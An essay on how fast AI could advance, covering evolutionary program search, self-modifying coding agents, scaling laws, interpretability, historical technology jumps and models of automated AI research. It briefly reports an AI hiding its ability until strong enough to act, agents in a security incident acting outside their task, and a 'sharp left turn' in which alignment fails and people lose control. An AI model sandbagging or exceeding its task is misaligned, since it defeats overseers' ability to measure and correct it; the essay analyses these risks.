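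Some of the genuine oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, and a simulation of the circuits did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell had difficulty explaining even these oscillators, although the circuits contained only ten transistors and the switches between them.

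*Superintelligence Now!*, an essay in the magazine How We Get To Next, retells the experiment as a warning and predicts that the designer of the first superintelligent machine will probably be a "blind watchmaker" of this kind. In its version, evolution settled on a reliable sine wave that turned out to come from other computers. The original paper's account is less dramatic. The radio signals were weak and fluctuating, and half the runs produced what the experimenters wanted.

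It is also more instructive, because Layzell knew that his score rewarded noise and had a good reason for it, but he could not list everything else in the laboratory that would satisfy the same score. Bird and Layzell suggest that tighter constraints would make evolved circuits easier to understand but would rule out the unconventional designs that make the method attractive.

### Evolving programs with language models

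Researchers have since applied evolutionary search to computer code, using language models instead of random mutation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which the company's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database keeps the promising ones as parents for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection and calls the evaluator, which the user normally supplies, the "fitness function".

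AlphaEvolve's results are useful and varied:

- A rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources on average.
- A faster way of dividing up a large matrix multiplication sped up that part of Gemini's code by 23 per cent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.
- A new algorithm multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, which improved on a method from 1969.
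- On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent.

By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), its algorithms were running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

The data-centre rule is ordinary code that engineers can read and debug, which Google DeepMind lists as one of the rule's advantages. So blind search can produce something people understand. Bird and Layzell's circuits were hard to understand because anything physical could affect them, whereas a program consists of instructions that people designed to be readable.

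People also do much of the work in such a search. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours, but mathematical problems often come with a ready-made way to score solutions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes projects in which specialists spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The specialists often worked out what they wanted by looking at the results it produced.

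The Darwin Gödel Machine uses evolutionary search to improve the program that does the searching. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine was a theoretical AI that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The search began with one simple coding agent, a language model with a program around it that lets it run commands and edit files. At each step, an agent examined its test results, proposed an improvement and rewrote its own program. An archive kept every version that could still edit code, and any of them could be the starting point for the next version.

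After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20 per cent. On a second test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun making several attempts at a task and picking the best. These improvements also helped models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved program scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 per cent for the original.

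The successful line of descent contains two versions, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. Nothing about these versions showed that they were worth keeping until their descendants succeeded. A search that kept only the latest version did worse than one that kept the full archive, because a bad change held back every version after it.

But the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the program around the language model, not the model's weights, and people had fixed the rules for choosing parents. Later systems have loosened the second restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something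 important, such as safety, self-modification could make the omission worse with each generation.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much these searches really invent, using 121 runs of four similar open systems. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings. About 30 per cent of the lines that a run added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. After the researchers tuned the settings of fifteen half-finished mathematical programs by a standard method, thirteen did at least as well as the best program from the full run.

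Some of the gains were also specific to the test, which is a milder form of the radio problem. Two of the four systems improved on visible tests but got worse on hidden ones for at least 30 per cent of the contest problems they attempted.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, and gave a language model the same instructions ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about three quarters of the original score. Anyone running such a search can roughly predict how good the result will be, but has very little idea what the program will look like. The same is true of training large models.

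### Predicting the average better than the particular

Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". He says that people repeat a simple optimisation step using an almost unimaginable amount of compute, which produces a system so complex that studying it resembles neuroscience. OpenAI makes testable predictions before it trains a large model, but he calls the large training runs experiments and says the results sometimes surprise the company. His essay later argues for slower development, which gives him a reason to stress the surprises, but a company selling these models would normally prefer to appear in full control of them.

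The predictions that work best concern the average loss. Researchers have found that it falls along a smooth curve as training compute, C, increases:

L = L₀ + aC^(−b)

L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate a and b from small training runs. If ten times the compute reduces the removable part of the loss from 1.0 to 0.9, a hundred times should reduce it to 0.81. OpenAI used a curve of this type to forecast the final loss of GPT-4, which it released in 2023, from much smaller models.

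The average loss is predictable because it combines trillions of predictions of every kind, so it reveals little about any one ability. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those words falls from 3.0 to 0.1 as the network learns to add. The average loss falls by about 0.00003, too little to notice on the curve. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to forecast. On one task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

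In 2022 a team led by Jason Wei at Google gave the name "emergent abilities" to those that small models lack and larger ones have, such as adding three-digit numbers. Plotted against model size, the scores stayed near zero and then shot up, so extrapolating from small models would have missed them. The next year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. If an answer is 20 words long and counts only when every word is right, steady improvement on each word looks like a sudden leap:

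| Chance of getting each word right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When the Stanford researchers gave partial credit instead, many of the leaps turned into smooth curves. But in 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Schaeffer and others also found that multiple-choice results are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong answer.

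The Stanford argument is right that a sudden jump in a score doesn't have to reflect a sudden change inside the model. It is less reassuring about prediction, because someone who needs a working 20-word answer can't use one that earns only partial credit. Researchers can also plot a smooth curve only for abilities that somebody has thought to test. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues observed that users and creators routinely find abilities in a large model years after its training.

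### Reading the finished network

If people could read the weights, they might find such abilities without guessing what to test. For years this looked very difficult. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron, a network's basic computing unit, was not a natural unit for understanding the network, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. If so, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could study the network.

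In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats each sign, or "pole", separately. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found just 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

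He thinks much of the apparent muddle arises because neurons begin responding to related things as they develop. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. The percentages come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how weak a response one counts and what one regards as a single function.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides similar evidence. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds "John" both for John of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. It has the same effect in both cases,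 although a list of the subjects that activate it would suggest that it mixes unrelated concepts. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used the neurons to help find behaviours hidden in modified models. They also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge, appear to hide it instead. Testing only the model's answers could easily have missed this.

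Scale is still a problem, because even if each neuron is readable, the number that someone has to read together can keep growing as models get larger. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that a word used raised one model's loss by just 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, down from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma still needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word as the smallest.

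These findings are good evidence that trained networks need not be inscrutable, but they are less relevant to whether anyone designed the networks' abilities. An anatomist can explain what every valve in a heart does, even though the heart evolved. Researchers can now identify what a neuron does after training, but they can't yet specify the neurons they want and have training produce them.

### What "blind" establishes

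The fifth premise of the argument, that nobody designs the resulting minds in detail, is therefore true of today's AI. This does not imply that progress will be fast, since natural selection also works without a designer and is very slow. It also does not imply that people have no influence over the result. Developers who wanted models that could write programs and do mathematics got such models by training them on programs and mathematics.

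Developers can write down a loss or a test, but these cover only part of what they care about, and many different sets of weights can satisfy them equally well. They have no way to specify everything else about the result. An engineer can calculate how a bridge will behave under a load it has never carried. Pachocki says that OpenAI, by contrast, has no satisfactory theory of how its models generalise, meaning how they will behave in situations unlike their training, and that it seems unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

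Enough testing can make up for the lack of such a theory if later cases resemble the ones tested. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and trials can show that a drug is safe without explaining why, because later patients are similar to those in the trial. Tests of AI systems are less informative because the systems keep getting new tools and harder tasks, and a more capable system can do things that did not need to be tested for in its predecessors.

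Pachocki gives the example of a security incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents kept to one limit from their training and did not try to manipulate people, but they took other actions outside their task that went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them elsewhere. OpenAI had influenced their behavior without knowing which of its lessons would carry over.

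## Whether machine ability could jump past the human level

Developers can't foresee every ability that a training run will produce, so one run might produce a far more capable model than they expected. AI could then go from clearly below the human level to far above it between one model and the next. This would be a discontinuity, though a takeoff could also be fast without one.

Whether progress is gradual or sudden matters because a jump would give little warning. If progress is gradual, people can test systems slightly below the human level, see how they behave and persuade governments to prepare, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. After a jump, they would have to rely on safety methods they had never tried on anything comparable. A jump might simplify control in one way, because whoever built the system would be far ahead of everyone else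 and could act without bargaining with rivals.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Evolution seems to have produced such a jump once. Humans and chimpanzees separated only about seven million years ago, and their brains still have much the same structure. Yet humans have built cities and rockets, while chimpanzees live in small groups in the forest. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees. Only the second of these increases had a dramatic effect, letting one species take over the planet. AI developers might likewise enlarge their models several times with ordinary results before one further enlargement produces extraordinary results.

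Astral Codex Ten scales the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the 66 years from the start of AI research to the debate in 2021, while admitting that the comparison is forced. On that scale, seven million years become about eleven months.

Christiano answers that natural selection didn't favour chimpanzees for designing technology or doing science. A few simple changes might have made them much better at both, but didn't spread because they would have done little for a chimpanzee's survival. Ability could therefore rise quickly once selection began to favour it. AI developers look for useful abilities directly, so they should find the easy improvements early. Christiano's general rule is that a slightly worse version of any valuable system usually comes first, because it is easier to build and almost as useful.

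Yudkowsky replies that human brains turned out to be far more general than their evolved tasks required. People evolved to chip flint and outwit each other, and the same brains later designed nuclear power stations. He accepts that AI progress should look different from evolution's because developers are aiming for generality, but he doesn't accept that somebody must first build a system with most of human ability and a tenth of the impact.

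Christiano's side of this argument is more convincing for improvements that developers can reach in small steps, because strong demand gives them a reason to look for them. Demand helps much less if developers don't know what they are looking for. Richard Ngo criticises Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but reports that writing the critique moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

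Humans may also owe their success to culture rather than better brains. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the economist Robin Hanson argues, and Yudkowsky disputes, that people pulled ahead because they could save what they learned and pass it on. Language made the copying more precise, and free hands gave people more uses for what they copied. In Hanson's account, culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough abilities to support it, so a small biological difference could take one species past the threshold and leave another behind. Chimpanzees couldn't copy humans well enough to catch up, whereas people who came late to farming or industry still gained a great deal.

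Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also draws on the human case when he predicts a "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem*, he expects AI systems at some point to "work really well in domains really far beyond the environments of their training". Ability in these domains would let the systems reshape the world, as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He expects their alignment, meaning the fit between their goals and what people intended, not to carry over to the new domains. People would then lose control at about the same time as the systems' ability jumped.

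Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal learns all its life, but its offspring inherit its genes and almost nothing of what it learned. Pope supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment. If culture passes on even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times as fast as it could through genes. On this account, human brains improved gradually, and ability jumped when culture began to preserve more of what people learned.

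AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into one long training run instead of starting millions of short ones and deleting the results. Pope concludes that AI could not make a comparable gain by keeping learning that is now lost.

This explains well why a small biological change could have had enormous effects, but the details are less certain than it implies. Songbirds learn songs from adults, and young monkeys copy older ones, so animals were passing on some of their learning long before humans existed. Something else, perhaps language, must have made this kind of learning so much more productive in humans. Nobody knows exactly what it was, so it is hard to be sure that AI has no equivalent.

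Current models, like animals, have trouble passing on what they learn. When a model works something out in a conversation, its weights stay the same, and the next conversation starts without the discovery unless someone has saved it. Millions of copies can solve the same problem separately. A good method for pooling what they learn would resemble the arrival of culture, although developers already do some of this by giving models notes and training new models on old transcripts. Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible through AI systems that contribute to AI research or gather their own training data. He expects it to be less abrupt than the human transition and easier for people to study in advance.

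### How wide the human range is

Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both argued that human intelligence occupies a narrow band on the scale of possible minds. The gap between a dull person and Einstein, which looks huge to people, may be tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a person, or between a person and the best mind that physics allows.

Suppose ability is scored from 0 to 1,000, all humans score between 480 and 500, and AI starts at 0 and gains 10 points a year. AI would take 48 years to reach the bottom of the human range and two more to reach the top. Although its progress would be steady, people would see machines that had been stupid for half a century suddenly become cleverer than everyone.

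However, crossing even a narrow range could take twenty years instead of two if progress gets harder near the human level. Chess programs took about thirty years to get from the level of an ordinary club player to beating the world champion in 1997. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017, went from the level of roughly the thousandth-best human player to better than the best in about a day of training. But that day came after years of research, including earlier versions that had already beaten champions. How quickly a finished method crosses the human range is therefore a poor guide to how long people will take to find the method.

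There is also no single human level. Machines passed people at arithmetic long before chess, and at chess long before they could hold a conversation. This spreads the transition out, because each new ability has its own effects. It also means that when machines gain the last missing ability, they will already be far better than people at others.

### A missing idea and the hardware waiting for it

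A new method could also cause a jump by making much better use of existing computers. This is the compute overhang that Altman hopes to keep small by starting early. An overhang can build up even while every chip is busy, if the chips are all running a method far worse than the best one possible. So the objection that AI companies would never leave valuable hardware idle doesn't rule out an overhang.

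In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that such a method exists, because the brain uses it. He describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as one fairly uniform learning method repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome. Humans later invented farming, science and computers without any redesign of the brain. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple recipe for general intelligence remains to be discovered, and that language models don't have it and never will.

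Byrnes guesses that a system using this recipe could learn to think at human level and speed on a single chip of the kind sold for computer games. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of work and zero to two calendar years, even without AI systems doing the research. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known, so governments would gain little by watching the largest data centres.

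If one H100 chip were enough to run a human-level mind, the Colossus 2 data centre alone could run about 1.5 million such minds as soon as its owners knew how to create one.

Christiano's rule gives a reason to expect a less abrupt change. The first working version of a brain-like method would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as the brain. Someone with a huge cluster would then get useful results long before the method could run on a gaming chip. Developers would also try combining it with language models, which would smooth the change further. Even a simple recipe can take a long time to perfect. Thousands of people have spent years improving the recipe for language models, which is short.

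Byrnes replies that training a brain-like system to imitate people would hinder it, because it needs to work things out for itself. He also expects a version missing one essential part to do nothing that language models can't already do better. Evolution is some evidence against this, since it can only build a brain through steps that are each useful, or at least harmless. But engineers don't have to follow the same order, just as someone who copies a steam engine one part at a time may have a machine that does nothing until the last part goes in.

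The weakest part of the case is its low estimate of what current AI can do. Byrnes expected language models to remain everyday research aids, like search engines. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as a problem that could have a simple answer and still go unsolved. In November 2026 mathematicians proved it with AI. The proof doesn't rule out a much better method, and AI that can do original mathematics might help to find one. But the proof makes it less likely that everything depends on an idea that current AI lacks.

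### One large insight or many small ones

Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate in 2008 with a similar question, which was how likely a single AI was to go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

Hanson argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, made by a large community of builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext at a single public event. The team was years ahead of everyone else and had a plan for improving its own productivity, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools needed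 thousands more small insights, which other people supplied over decades.

Hanson also pointed out that growth sped up greatly, and stayed faster, with the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry. The gains were shared more widely each time. He thought this was because information leaked more easily, which let latecomers copy the leaders. Firms also buy from one another and share standards, which makes it hard for one firm to leave the rest behind.

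Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had improved the wrong thing. If better tools speed up a task by 50 per cent, but the task accounts for only 5 per cent of a team's performance, the team gets 2.5 per cent better. If the task accounts for half, the team gets 25 per cent better, which may be enough to find the next improvement. Copying and pasting saved Engelbart's team some typing, but they did most of the work in their heads, which tools could not improve. Yudkowsky made the same objection to Hanson's economic models, which described growth among people whose brains never changed.

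This answers the Engelbart example well, but it doesn't show that one team would make the crucial improvement alone. The past eighteen years fit Hanson's view better on that point. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to learn from a small group of programmers at first, using little data and computing power. Hanson wrote in 2011 that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", which fairly describes how companies have built language models. Those companies are large and combine many small improvements, and their rivals usually catch up within months.

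Hanson made mistakes too. He expected computer copies of human brains to come before other human-level AI, and he admired Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. His record also covers only the period in which people did nearly all the research, while Yudkowsky's main claim is about what happens once machines do it.

### How often technologies have jumped

Both sides in these debates chose examples that suited them. Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, while Christiano cited chess programs and economic growth. AI Impacts tried to be more systematic in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020). Its researchers collected possible jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. For each one, they looked for a measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and gathered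 historical records. This gave them 38 trends.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose the record five years ago was 600 units, it had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the invention arrived 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new record broke it.

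Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps, including these:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
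| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |

The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so the 32 per cent that had a large, robust jump is roughly an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately reports big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share falls to 8 per cent. These figures cover jumps at any time in a trend's history, so a jump just as AI reaches the human level should be less likely.

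The two trends from AI itself were smooth. The best chess program never got more than ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people remember as a breakthrough, was only a few years ahead of its trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that single features, such as the size of a ship, jumped much more often than measures of overall performance. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but it was inaccurate, carried little explosive and was not much use as a weapon. Even nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, weren't clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. This supports Christiano's argument, since AI companies are looking for overall usefulness.

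The transatlantic flight supports the other side. Aeroplanes got a little faster and flew a little further every year after 1903, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best ships, so more than a decade of steady progress in speed appeared in the record as a single jump. In the same way, an AI system that can already write, program and calculate better than most people, but can't yet be relied on to finish a long project, could become far more useful when that last ability improves. Grace notes that someone who followed the trends in rocket speed could have predicted a similar jump for missiles.

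AI Impacts' measure also has a drawback when people apply it to AI, which improves so quickly that a few years of progress is a great deal. With training compute growing about fivefold a year, a new method that cut the compute needed a thousandfold would be worth

ln 1,000 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 4.3 years

of growth. It could transform the field overnight and still be too small for AI Impacts to count. The rarity of hundred-year jumps is therefore only mildly reassuring.

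### Test scores that leap

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, look like a recent example of a jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

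All-or-nothing marking or the choice of puzzles can make a test score jump even when ability rises smoothly. Suppose a model solves every puzzle whose difficulty is below its ability. One test's puzzles are spread evenly between difficulty 95 and 105, and another's between 0 and 200. The model's ability rises by 10 points every few months.

| Model's ability | Score on the narrow test | Score on the broad test |
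|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0% | 40% |
| 90 | 0% | 45% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 110 | 100% | 55% |

Scores on the narrow test stay near zero, rise suddenly and then level off, while scores on the broad test climb steadily. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the narrow test, because its designers chose puzzles that people could solve and current models could not. Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, had a similar history. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent eighteen months later.

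The same model scored 70.3 per cent in one run and 100 per cent in the other, so better use of it added nearly 30 percentage points. That gap is itself a small overhang. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains also came from better use of an unchanged model.

Broad measures of AI ability have risen much more steadily. Google DeepMind's internal index has climbed at a steady rate. Epoch AI's index began rising faster around September 2024, but after two years it was only 16 points above the old trend, or less than three years ahead of it, and that lead built up gradually. Grace found that sharp changes in the rate of progress often go with jumps, so the speedup may still be a reason to watch for one.

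The research organisation METR measures an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of leading models had risen from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had doubled about every seven months, and perhaps every four months since 2024. At those rates, it would have reached between 7 and 34 hours by November 2026. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is roughly in line with that trend.

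Smooth progress is less reassuring to someone who cares about a particular threshold. Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. All these measures are also reliable only if the models are doing their best. Yudkowsky has suggested that an AI with hostile plans might hide its ability until it was strong enough to act, so people would see slow progress followed by a jump.

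Even the time horizon could jump without any sudden change in the model. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 10 per cent of the hours it works has an even chance of finishing a task of about six and a half hours. If the rate falls to 1 per cent, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 hours. An agent that could find and repair nearly all its own mistakes might keep working for months, even if it made them almost as often as before. Researchers could anticipate this jump if they tracked how often agents recover from mistakes, as well as how long they can work.

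## AI systems that help build better AI systems

Even gradual progress in AI can become very fast if each advance speeds up the next. AI research consists mostly of thinking, programming and running experiments on computers, and AI systems can do more of this work every year. If they come to do nearly all of it, every improvement in AI will also improve the systems doing the research. Good's intelligence explosion depends on these systems improving faster than the research gets harder, and economists have recently tried to measure whether they would.

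### The loop

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of a model that can do everything its human researchers do. The copies look for better software, which here means the algorithms, training data and code behind a model. After some months they find changes that let an equally good model run on half as much computation. The same chips can now run 20,000 copies, which look for further improvements, though the earlier copies have already found the easiest ones. The company could also use the discoveries to train a more capable model, which would give it better researchers rather than more of them.

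AI systems can help build better AI systems without new factories or power stations. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software partly for that reason. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, co-wrote the paper with Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, among others, so the idea has support inside the companies that would automate the research.

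AI systems already help improve the models they run on, but only slightly. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. That saving makes little difference to how soon the next Gemini arrives, and people still decide what to do with it.

A fully automated workforce could be enormous. Language models read and write text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion of them a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing one by the other gives

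10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20 million researchers.

Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, while the leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that no capacity is set aside for paying customers. But even a hundredth of the lowest figure would be 20,000 researchers.

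### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one point. If effort doubles from 100 to 200 units a month while recalcitrance rises from 10 to 40 units per point, progress slows from 10 points a month to 5.

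The ratio is true almost by definition, so using it to make predictions requires knowing how effort and recalcitrance change. Bostrom argued that effort could be high, and recalcitrance low, for long enough to make a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance too weak. For example, Bostrom suggests that an AI trained on a small database might improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress, or that programmers might quickly find shortcuts in the first computer copy of a human brain. Thorstad accepts that a new technology often has easy early improvements, but sees no reason to expect such gains to continue all the way to superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of the examples, because plausible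 stories can't show whether recalcitrance rises faster than effort, which is a quantitative question.

### Writing the condition down

Most recent work uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan and colleagues give it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is software quality, usually how much a system achieves per unit of compute. If this year's models need a third as much compute as last year's for the same results, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising. E is effective research labour, the total research work that people and AI systems do.

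The exponent λ describes how well research labour scales. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = A^(−β) E^λ

If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of A halves the growth rate.

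While people do the research, E depends on how many of them the company hires. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this gives

growth rate = k^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If they are equal, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if λ is smaller, it slows down. Good left out the condition for acceleration, which researchers usually state as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort.

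More intuitively, r is the number of times software quality eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. It is 1 if quality doubles and 2 if quality quadruples.

### Nine doublings

To see how fast the loop might run, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI, which give an r of about 1.4. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. That is about sixfold a year. Nine doublings then take

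4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then software quality has risen 512-fold and is growing more than ten times as fast as at the start. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. If the doubling time had stayed at 4.5 months, the same nine doublings would have taken 40 months.

If λ is instead 0.80 and everything else stays the same, r is about 0.8, and each doubling takes 16 per cent longer than the last.

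| Doubling of software quality | Months, if λ = 1.40 | Months, if λ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Third | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 10.8 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| All nine together | 17 | 78 |

With the lower λ, progress eventually slows to about a quarter of its original pace. Software still becomes 512 times as good, but this takes six and a half years, which would give people much more time to react.

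Taken literally, the faster case leads to infinite software quality after about 19 months, but physical limits would push r below 1 long before then.

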